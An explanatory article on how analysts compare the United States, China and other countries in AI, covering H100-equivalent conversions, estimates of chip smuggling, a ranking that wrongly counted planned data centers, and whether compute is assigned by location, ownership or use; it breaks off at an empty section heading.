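# How the United States, China and other countries compare in AI by computing power and distance from general intelligence

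## What is being compared, and why these two yardsticks

Analysts compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by two yardsticks. One is an input, computing power or "compute", meaning either the processing capacity of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models or the amount of calculation they do with them. The other is a result, how close a country's best models come to general intelligence, which is roughly the full range of what a human mind can do. A country's position can look quite different on the two, and much of the dispute over who is ahead comes from people using one yardstick to draw conclusions about the other.

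### Chips, operations and what they go to

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks, which now underlie most of what people call AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or "weights". To train it, a developer runs data through it, computes how far its outputs are from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats.

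Computing work is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that allows for very large and very small values. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H800, a chip that the American designer Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training reaches only 15 to 35 percent of the peak.

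Those two numbers are enough to convert a number of chips into an amount of computing work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 30 percent of its peak speed, a single H800 would need nearly 11,000 years to perform that many operations, while about 43,000 of them would need three months.

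Developers use their chips for more than training models for release. They also run experiments, which include testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that stay internal. Once a model is finished, they run it for users, which is called inference. Each answer takes very little compute, but a popular product gives an enormous number of them.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6 percent of that. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These are shares of money. The final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. According to Epoch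 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the 2024 ratio still held that year, final training runs used roughly a twentieth of the company's compute. A country may therefore have plenty of chips for one excellent training run but too few for the research and inference that go with it.

### Why states count compute

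Governments have come to treat compute as a national resource, somewhat like energy. Sastry and colleagues, a group of academics and policy researchers that includes several OpenAI staff, explain why in arguing that states should govern AI through its hardware. Chips are countable physical objects with published specifications, and large numbers of them sit in data centers that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. They are also scarce in a way that data and algorithms are not. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip running one company's calculation is unavailable to everyone else.

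Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs. This concentration makes it easier for governments to intervene. Since October 2022, the United States has limited what China can buy through export controls, which restrict the sale or use abroad of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

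Compute is a useful yardstick because it has historically been closely tied to how capable models are. OpenAI increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models up to GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so training compute is only a guide to capability.

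The extent to which better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips is still debated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a shortage pushes labs towards risky methods that save a lot of compute when they work, and gives the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an example of a developer with good research taste and limited hardware. But testing whether a method works at scale also requires chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and calls algorithmic progress "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic, an American lab that competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, has an interest in that conclusion. The spending figures above do support the weaker claim that research consumes most of a developer's non-inference compute.

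Preferring a yardstick because it is easy to read carries a risk. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the output of AI development by how easily an outsider can detect and quantify them. Compute scores high on both counts, while the trained model, which governments care about most, scores low. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas calls the temptation to measure what is easy to count "legibility theater". Harithas still recommends compute as the principal unit for comparing the United States and China.

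### General intelligence and the order of arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ, for example, on whether the system must match an ordinary adult or the best expert in each field, and this choice can shift a forecast of AGI by years. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

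Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable successors. It comes in degrees. At the low end, people do the research and AI helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers already doing this routinely, using AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. At the high end, AI systems would do all of the research, and each generation would produce the next.

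If better models speed up the research that leads to still better models, a small lead could grow into a large one. This possibility is the main reason people in governments and labs think it could matter who reaches AGI first. Harithas describes strategic planners who expect that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". US cabinet members use similar but milder terms. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

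Anthropic gives more specific reasons. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, and a government that had such a model first could have used it to break into other countries' infrastructure before they had repaired the flaws. The company also expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would spread to other technologies. And it believes that the political system in which the strongest AI appears will shape the rules for its use. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that urges democracies to build data centers together, likewise argues that the countries that host the hardware will influence who controls AI and how people use it.

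Whether a lead would compound depends on two things that nobody has yet measured well. One is how efficiently extra compute speeds up research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, given equally good models, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts that run side by side. This is close to a square-root relationship, in which four times the chips gives twice the speed.

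The other is leakage, which lets a follower benefit from a leader's work. The follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), steal the stronger model's weights, or learn which ideas worked and skip the failed experiments. Parrack, who argues that the United States has room to slow down its frontier research, calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" as long as rivals can take it in these ways. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research budgets. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and they draw no firm conclusion from their sample of three companies.

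Comparing countries by compute and distance from AGI leaves out much of what Beijing is trying to do. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives the United States "the decisive advantage" if everything comes down to compute and a race to AGI, but finds that Chinese policymakers, and China's AI industry as a whole, are more interested in making models efficient and getting people and businesses to use them. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because there may be no finish line, and concedes that faster adoption could give China advantages that outweigh its weaker models.

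### Inputs and outputs, levels and growth

Compute is an input to AI development, and model capability is an output. Each can be measured as a level at one date or as a rate of change. These choices can lead to very different conclusions about how countries compare, as an invented example shows.

Suppose country A has 1,000 AI chips and country B has 300. In A, ten companies own 100 chips each and reserve half for customers, so each has 50 left for research and training. In B, one lab has 200 chips and uses them all for research and training. A has more than three times as much compute, but B may well have the better model. Now suppose A's stock grows by 40 percent a year while B's doubles. After a year, A has 1,400 chips and B has 600. A's lead has grown from 700 chips to 800, but the ratio has fallen from 3.3 to 2.3, so it would be correct to report either that the gap is widening or that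 it is narrowing. If these growth rates continue, B overtakes A in the fourth year.

A large gap in chips can coexist with a small gap between the best models, partly because a country can concentrate its chips in one project. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one lab to keep up, and judges that in the near term it can. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* likewise ties a country's strength in AI to the compute in its largest single project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary in favor of export controls, explains China's competitive models in a similar way, arguing that controls affect any individual training run less than they affect a whole ecosystem of companies that need chips. Harithas expects concentration to stop working eventually, as the largest training runs grow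 to need millions of GPUs.

Comparing only the best models also has a limitation, because it shows what one copy can do but not how many copies a country can run. Parrack argues that if the two countries' models become equally good, the side with several times the compute could still put several times as many AI workers into its economy or military. A country needs compute both to develop AI capability and to use it.

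Data centers need power as well as chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, the analyst Dan Wang counts nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity added in China since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. A ranking by new generating capacity would therefore put China far ahead, but Wang thinks the shortage of chips is the binding constraint.

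Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* argues that comparisons at a single date draw attention away from the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a figure for a country's compute means little without its date.

### The standings in late 2026

The United States is first on both yardsticks and China is second. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. All other countries are far behind, including the middle powers, states such as France, Japan or the United Kingdom that have significant resources but no frontier AI industry on the American or Chinese scale.

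## Counting a country's AI chips in one unit

A country's stock of AI chips mixes models from different makers and years, and the newest can do several times as many operations per second as the oldest, so counting chips alone is misleading. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch AI's finding that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the computing power. On those figures, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit. They also have to find out how many chips of each kind there are, which is harder than the conversion.

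### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a regularly updated database of what the largest chip designers have sold, uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

The rated speed is the peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are eight binary digits long. Shorter numbers make the arithmetic faster but less exact, and the major labs now commonly use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On most chips, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so a count based on 16-bit ratings usually gives much the same ratios. The count should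 use the "dense" rating for every chip, because Nvidia also advertises a rating twice as high that applies only when half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

Some analysts use Nvidia's newer B300 as the reference chip instead. Epoch AI counts each B300 as about 2.5 H100s in its list of chip clusters, so converting a total from H100-equivalents to B300-equivalents reduces it to about two-fifths of the original number but leaves every country's share the same.

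A hypothetical Chinese company has 60,000 AI chips of three kinds. It has 10,000 of Nvidia's B200, a powerful chip that US rules bar from China, and 30,000 of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier version of those rules. The other 20,000 are Ascend 910Cs from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes it is twice the 16-bit rating, which gives about 1,600 trillion operations per second. The table converts the fleet twice, first by rated speed and then by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits.

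| Chip | Number | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents by speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 22,700 | 8.0 | 23,900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 30,000 | 296 | 4,500 | 4.0 | 35,800 |
| Huawei 910C | 20,000 | 1,600 | 16,200 | 3.2 | 19,100 |
| Whole fleet | 60,000 | | 43,400 | | 78,800 |
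| *Reference: one H100* | | *1,979* | *1* | *3.35* | *1* |

The fleet is equivalent to 43,400 H100s by one measure and 78,800 by the other. The H20 accounts for most of the difference because it calculates slowly for its generation but has faster memory than the H100.

Whether calculation speed or memory bandwidth is the better measure depends on how the chip is used. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each piece. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so bandwidth tends to limit how fast a chip can serve users. In training, the chip applies each weight it reads to a large batch of data, so calculation speed matters more.

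The choice between rated speed and memory bandwidth makes a large difference to real totals. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as around 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 million chips at the H20's rated speed. By memory bandwidth, the same chips would count as nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, eight times as many. A comparison based on rated speed therefore reflects China's ability to train models better than its ability to run them.

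Epoch AI has begun to correct for this with an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as speed, which Li (2026) introduces in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

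Converting chips also introduces some error, because published ratings vary. Ratings for Huawei's older 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a factor of 1.4. But estimates of how many chips Huawei made vary more. For 2024, the *Financial Times* put 910B production at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein both put it at 450,000. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, possibly counting only those made entirely within China, while You and colleagues estimated about 800,000. They convert their own estimates to 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 530,000 for 2025.

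### Finding the number of chips

One way to count chips is to list the places that hold them. Epoch AI keeps a table of GPU clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together, and records each cluster's chips, owner, country and power supply. In May 2025, it found that about three-quarters of the computing performance on its list was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. National shares calculated from it are accurate only if it misses the same proportion in every country, and China is unusually opaque. The US Federal Reserve (2026) charts the same data and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. If the list included Chinese clusters only half as often as others, China's true share would have been 26 percent instead of 15 percent.

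Such lists are more useful for comparing individual sites, which matters if a country concentrates its chips in one project. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

A second approach starts from chip designers' sales. Most designers do not publish how many chips they sell, so You and colleagues estimate the number from revenue. AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in selling chips to outside customers, earned just over $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and its MI300X cost between $10,000 and $15,000. If all the revenue had come from that model, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 of them. But it sold several models at different prices, so the researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeat the calculation many times with prices and proportions drawn at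 random from plausible ranges, and report the spread of the results.

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so there are few sales to count. The Google estimate by You and colleagues starts from what the company pays Broadcom, its chip supplier. Their Amazon estimate starts from about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two known sites, which they judge from indirect evidence to be roughly half of the total.

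Epoch AI says that the five chip designers it first tracked (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. It later added Cambricon, another Chinese designer. For most of the estimates, the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the lower end. The Amazon figures are the least reliable, and the Nvidia figures are the most reliable because the company has disclosed some of its sales.

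Sales data are the best source for a world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put Epoch's total in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the AI Index 2026, gives roughly 17.1 million for 2025, according to a summary in BestHub's *2026 AI Index*. These totals include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* calculates that if installation takes six months, about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

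Sales data identify who bought the chips, but the chips may be in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips located outside China but excluding smuggled ones.

Customs records come closer to showing where chips are. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, where a processor and its memory are joined into a finished component, so analysts can follow the trade from there. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of Chinese production. The shares given earlier, 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China since 2022, come from this explorer. The American share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何, whose article wrongly places Epoch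 at the University of Washington but otherwise matches Epoch's own summary.

The accuracy of customs records depends on what traders declare. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

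Chips in transit are also hard to assign to a country. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so counting this stockpile as Chinese adds about 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's total.

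| Method | Period | US share | Chinese share | Coverage | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 10 to 20% of world performance | Misses more in secretive countries |
| Chip sales, by owner | End of 2025 | not comparable | just over 5% | Large majority of chips sold | Uncertain prices and volumes; leaves out smuggled chips |
| Customs and production | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Recorded trade and Chinese output | False declarations; chips in transit |

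All three figures for China's share put it a distant second, but they differ in date and in what they count, so they are not estimates of the same number. The customs figure is the best of the three for measuring installed compute, and the cluster figure is the weakest because its sample is so small.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips China could have obtained through every channel. A companion article provides a check on that total without counting chips, by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. A large gap between the two estimates would mean that at least one is wrong.

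### Estimating the chips that nobody declares

Smuggling is the largest unknown in China's total. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and then find a buyer in China (resale), so estimates of the two flows should roughly agree.

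Epoch AI collected cases of chip diversion from indictments and investigative journalism. They involve about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

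Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, though it also says that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the alleged number of chips, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper limit). If every alleged chip had arrived, a detection rate of one quarter would imply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. With the discounts, the median estimate is about 530,000.

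The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation because no one has measured it for chips. Epoch AI bases it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25 and 33 percent of cases, respectively. It reasonably expects a higher rate than for other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace their earlier shipments.

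To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, a method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Around the middle of those ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it assumes are about 18 percent of the total, and allowed for much larger sales in the months of 2025 when the US government had blocked the H20. Its median estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

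Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The result has a narrower range than either estimate, but the extra precision is justified only if their errors are independent. They may not be, since both estimates rely on investigative journalism and probably include some of the same chips. For example, if reporters have missed a whole kind of smuggling, both estimates are too low.

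Earlier estimates are lower but well within the range. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, using the CNAS figure for 2024 as a starting point. Epoch counts only 23 percent more chips than Zakaria, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47 percent higher because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Both estimates build on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

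Smuggling makes a large difference to China's total but a much smaller one to its comparison with the United States. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production at the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips raises this to about 1.5 million on the low estimate, about 1.9 million on the median and 2.8 million on the high estimate, in which case most of China's compute would be smuggled. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's stock, so including them would raise China's share in the sales-based count from just over 5 percent to just over 8 percent, close to the 10 percent in the customs-based count.

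Later evidence suggests that the true figure may be in the upper part of the range. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its total almost certainly understates the diversion. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to the power needs of whole data centers and the chips were all B200s, and less if many were older. But the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, which Epoch's estimate excludes.

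### A ranking that counted plans as chips

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the American data center company TRG Datacenters, gives very different results. It lists the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with 23.1 million. Saudi Arabia follows with 7.2 million, South Korea with 5.1 million, France with 2.4 million and India with 1.2 million. China is seventh with 400,000.

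These numbers cannot describe chips that existed in 2025. The AI Index puts the whole world at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, but the ranking's figures for ten countries add up to about 79 million, and its figure for the UAE alone is more than the world total.

TRG's totals mistakenly include planned clusters, even though its source, Epoch's list of clusters, has a column showing whether each one exists or is only planned. The list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents, and another planned UAE project at 2.5 million. Together they account for all but about 600,000 of the UAE's total. One 3-gigawatt project, planned for 2028, accounts for all of South Korea's 5.1 million. Planned projects also make up nearly all of the Saudi, French and Indian totals.

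The American figure has the same problem, because planned clusters make up at least 36 million of the 39.7 million. One rumored Meta campus, which Epoch AI marks as unlikely to be built, accounts for 20 million of the planned total.

Adding up the rows also counts some chips twice, because some projects appear more than once. The smaller UAE project, for example, is part of the 5-gigawatt campus. The figures for planned sites are very rough, because Epoch AI estimated the chips at many of them from only an announced power supply and a completion date. Its estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus works out to 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, whereas a cluster of B200s on the same list has a little over 1 million. The estimate assumes chips far more efficient than any that customers could buy in 2025.

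China's low position follows from the same mistake. Including planned clusters raises the rank of countries that announce their plans, so China, second on the list by existing clusters, fell behind five countries with large announcements. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was too little information about Chinese projects.

A reader can catch this kind of error without the underlying data. The first check is to add up the countries' chip counts and compare the total with the number that designers have sold worldwide. If the total is larger, the ranking must include something other than existing chips.

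Dividing a country's H100-equivalents by its number of chips is another way to check the total. TRG gives the UAE 188,000 chips, which works out at 123 H100-equivalents each, when the best chips on the market were worth about 2.5. China's figure is 0.6, which is plausible for a mixture of Huawei chips and older or restricted Nvidia ones. But this check can miss clusters that are only planned. France comes out at a believable 2.4 because Epoch's list gives both chip numbers and performance for the planned French sites. In such cases, readers have to look up whether the clusters are running and when they started.

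## Deciding which country the computing power belongs to

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data center in Malaysia, fills it with chips that have the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s, and rents all of them to a Chinese AI developer. An analyst could reasonably assign that computing power to Malaysia because the chips are there, to the United States because an American company owns them, or to China because a Chinese company uses them.

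### Location, ownership and use

If computing power is assigned by location, the site counts as Malaysia's. This method measures a country's installed compute, meaning the chips within its borders, whoever owns or uses them. Malaysia supplies the land and power, and its courts can order the building closed. Counting by location is useful for questions about electricity supply or about which government could seize the chips in a crisis.

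If we assign computing power by ownership, chips that an American company rents out count toward the United States' total. The company collects the rent, chooses its customers, and can rent the chips to someone else when the contract ends.

Assigning computing power by use credits the Malaysian chips to China, because a Chinese developer rents them. This measures compute access, which is the compute a country's companies can use, including what they rent abroad. It is the best of the three measures for judging how good a country's next models could be, because the developer can train on rented chips just as it would on its own. It is also the hardest to apply, since rental contracts are mostly private.

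Whichever rule an analyst picks, each chip should count only once. Suppose American companies own 1,000 units of compute and Chinese companies own 100, and the Chinese companies rent another 300 from the American ones. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is 10 to 1 by ownership and 1.75 to 1 (700 to 400) by use. An analyst who adds the rented units to China's total without subtracting them from the American total counts those 300 units twice and gets 2.5 to 1.

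Real sites often involve more than three parties. The owner of the building may not own the chips in it. One hyperscaler leases about a fifth of China's data center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

Which country uses the computing power can be ambiguous too. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary by Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2026), describes American-owned data centers that rent chips to companies such as Together AI and Fireworks. These companies run Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for customers around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

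The Chinese developer gains users and sometimes money from this arrangement. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, requires businesses that serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it. But Moonshot cannot train its next model on the chips those businesses use. When comparing how much compute countries have for development, it makes more sense to credit the chips to the company that rents them than to the company whose model runs on them.

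### Why China's share can be 5, 10 or 15 percent

The most detailed ownership figures come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset. It takes estimates of how many chips each designer has sold and divides those chips among buyers, using financial disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that the data track ownership, not usage.

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself.

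Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the computing power, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share has fallen over time. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of Chinese companies' computing power, at least by rated speed, after American restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

The hyperscalers' 71 percent covers five companies' chips wherever they are, including any in Malaysia. Epoch's customs-based count gives the United States a similar share of new compute, 72 percent, but it covers chips in the United States, including those of smaller American companies and foreign ones. The American share by ownership must be higher than 71 percent, because it also includes companies outside the five, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave.

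The figures for China differ for similar reasons. Several numbers are in circulation:

| China's reported share | What it counts | Rule | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Ownership | World AI compute |
| Less than 5% | Chips that Chinese companies will own in 2026 | Ownership | The American total |
| About 10% | Compute added in China since 2022 | Location | Compute added worldwide |
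| 15% | Large clusters in China in May 2025 | Location | Clusters on Epoch's list |
| About 22% | Data center power of every kind, 2026 | Location | Data center power worldwide |

Much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, rather than from the choice between ownership and location. The 15 percent figure comes from the older and very incomplete list of clusters. AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop also gives China 15 percent.

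The second row compares China with the United States, not with the world. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the compute China is projected to own in 2026 at less than 5 percent of the United States' total. If the United States has about three-quarters of the world's compute, that would be less than 4 percent of the world total.

The 22 percent in the last row is based on Everlyn and colleagues' count of over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, 56 in the United States and about 31 in the rest of the world. Data center capacity is a poor guide to AI compute because it includes the ordinary computing behind websites, payments and video, and because a gigawatt of older or Chinese-made chips does less work than a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest. Even for this simpler quantity, published estimates for China have differed 15-fold.

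None of these shares includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. The imaginary Malaysian site would be about 0.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Assigning it to the country that uses it would raise China's share from just over 5 percent to nearly 6 percent, and ten such sites would roughly double China's share.

### What Chinese companies rent abroad

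Until November 2026, American rules made it much easier for a Chinese company to rent a powerful chip than to buy one. Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, to Chinese customers. Sales of the older H200 needed approval, reportedly with a limit of 75,000 chips per customer. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no such limit on renting either chip through a cloud, and it describes the amount of computing power that Chinese companies can get this way as unknown.

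The US government did not have a full picture either. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In May, Tan (2026) had argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Washington would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it kept trying to hold back Chinese AI.

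Pilz and Khan (2026) make the most direct attempt to quantify the difference between where compute is located and who uses it. Their December study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, projects that at the end of 2026 the United States will have about 11 times China's installed compute but only 8.1 times its compute access.

Those two ratios give a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose China has 1 unit of installed compute and the United States has 11. If American companies had access to 11 units, a ratio of 8.1 would mean that Chinese companies had access to 1.36. They would be renting 0.36 units abroad, or about a third as much as is installed in China. If all the rented chips were in the United States and were subtracted from the American total, the figure would be slightly lower,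 at 0.32. But American companies also use many chips in other countries. Counting those would raise their access above 11, and Chinese companies would have to rent more than a third of a unit for the ratio to be 8.1.

By this count, foreign clouds add substantially to China's computing power but do not bring it close to that of the United States. They may matter more to individual developers than one would guess from the total, because Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips that they cannot legally buy.

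The 11-to-1 ratio is higher than some other estimates. Epoch's customs-based shares, 72 and about 10 percent, imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, and Parrack uses 9 to 1. Timing explains part of the difference. Epoch's shares cover everything added since 2022, and the American share has been rising, so a projection for the end of 2026 should show a larger gap. Different assumptions about smuggling could explain some of the rest.

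Pilz and Khan also project that the five largest American developers will have on average about 10 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, with an 80 percent chance that the ratio is between 6 and 18. Measured by memory bandwidth, the ratio is 6.2, so the Chinese developers' disadvantage is probably smaller in running models than in training them. This fits the chips they have been able to buy, such as the H20.

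### From a national total to a single lab

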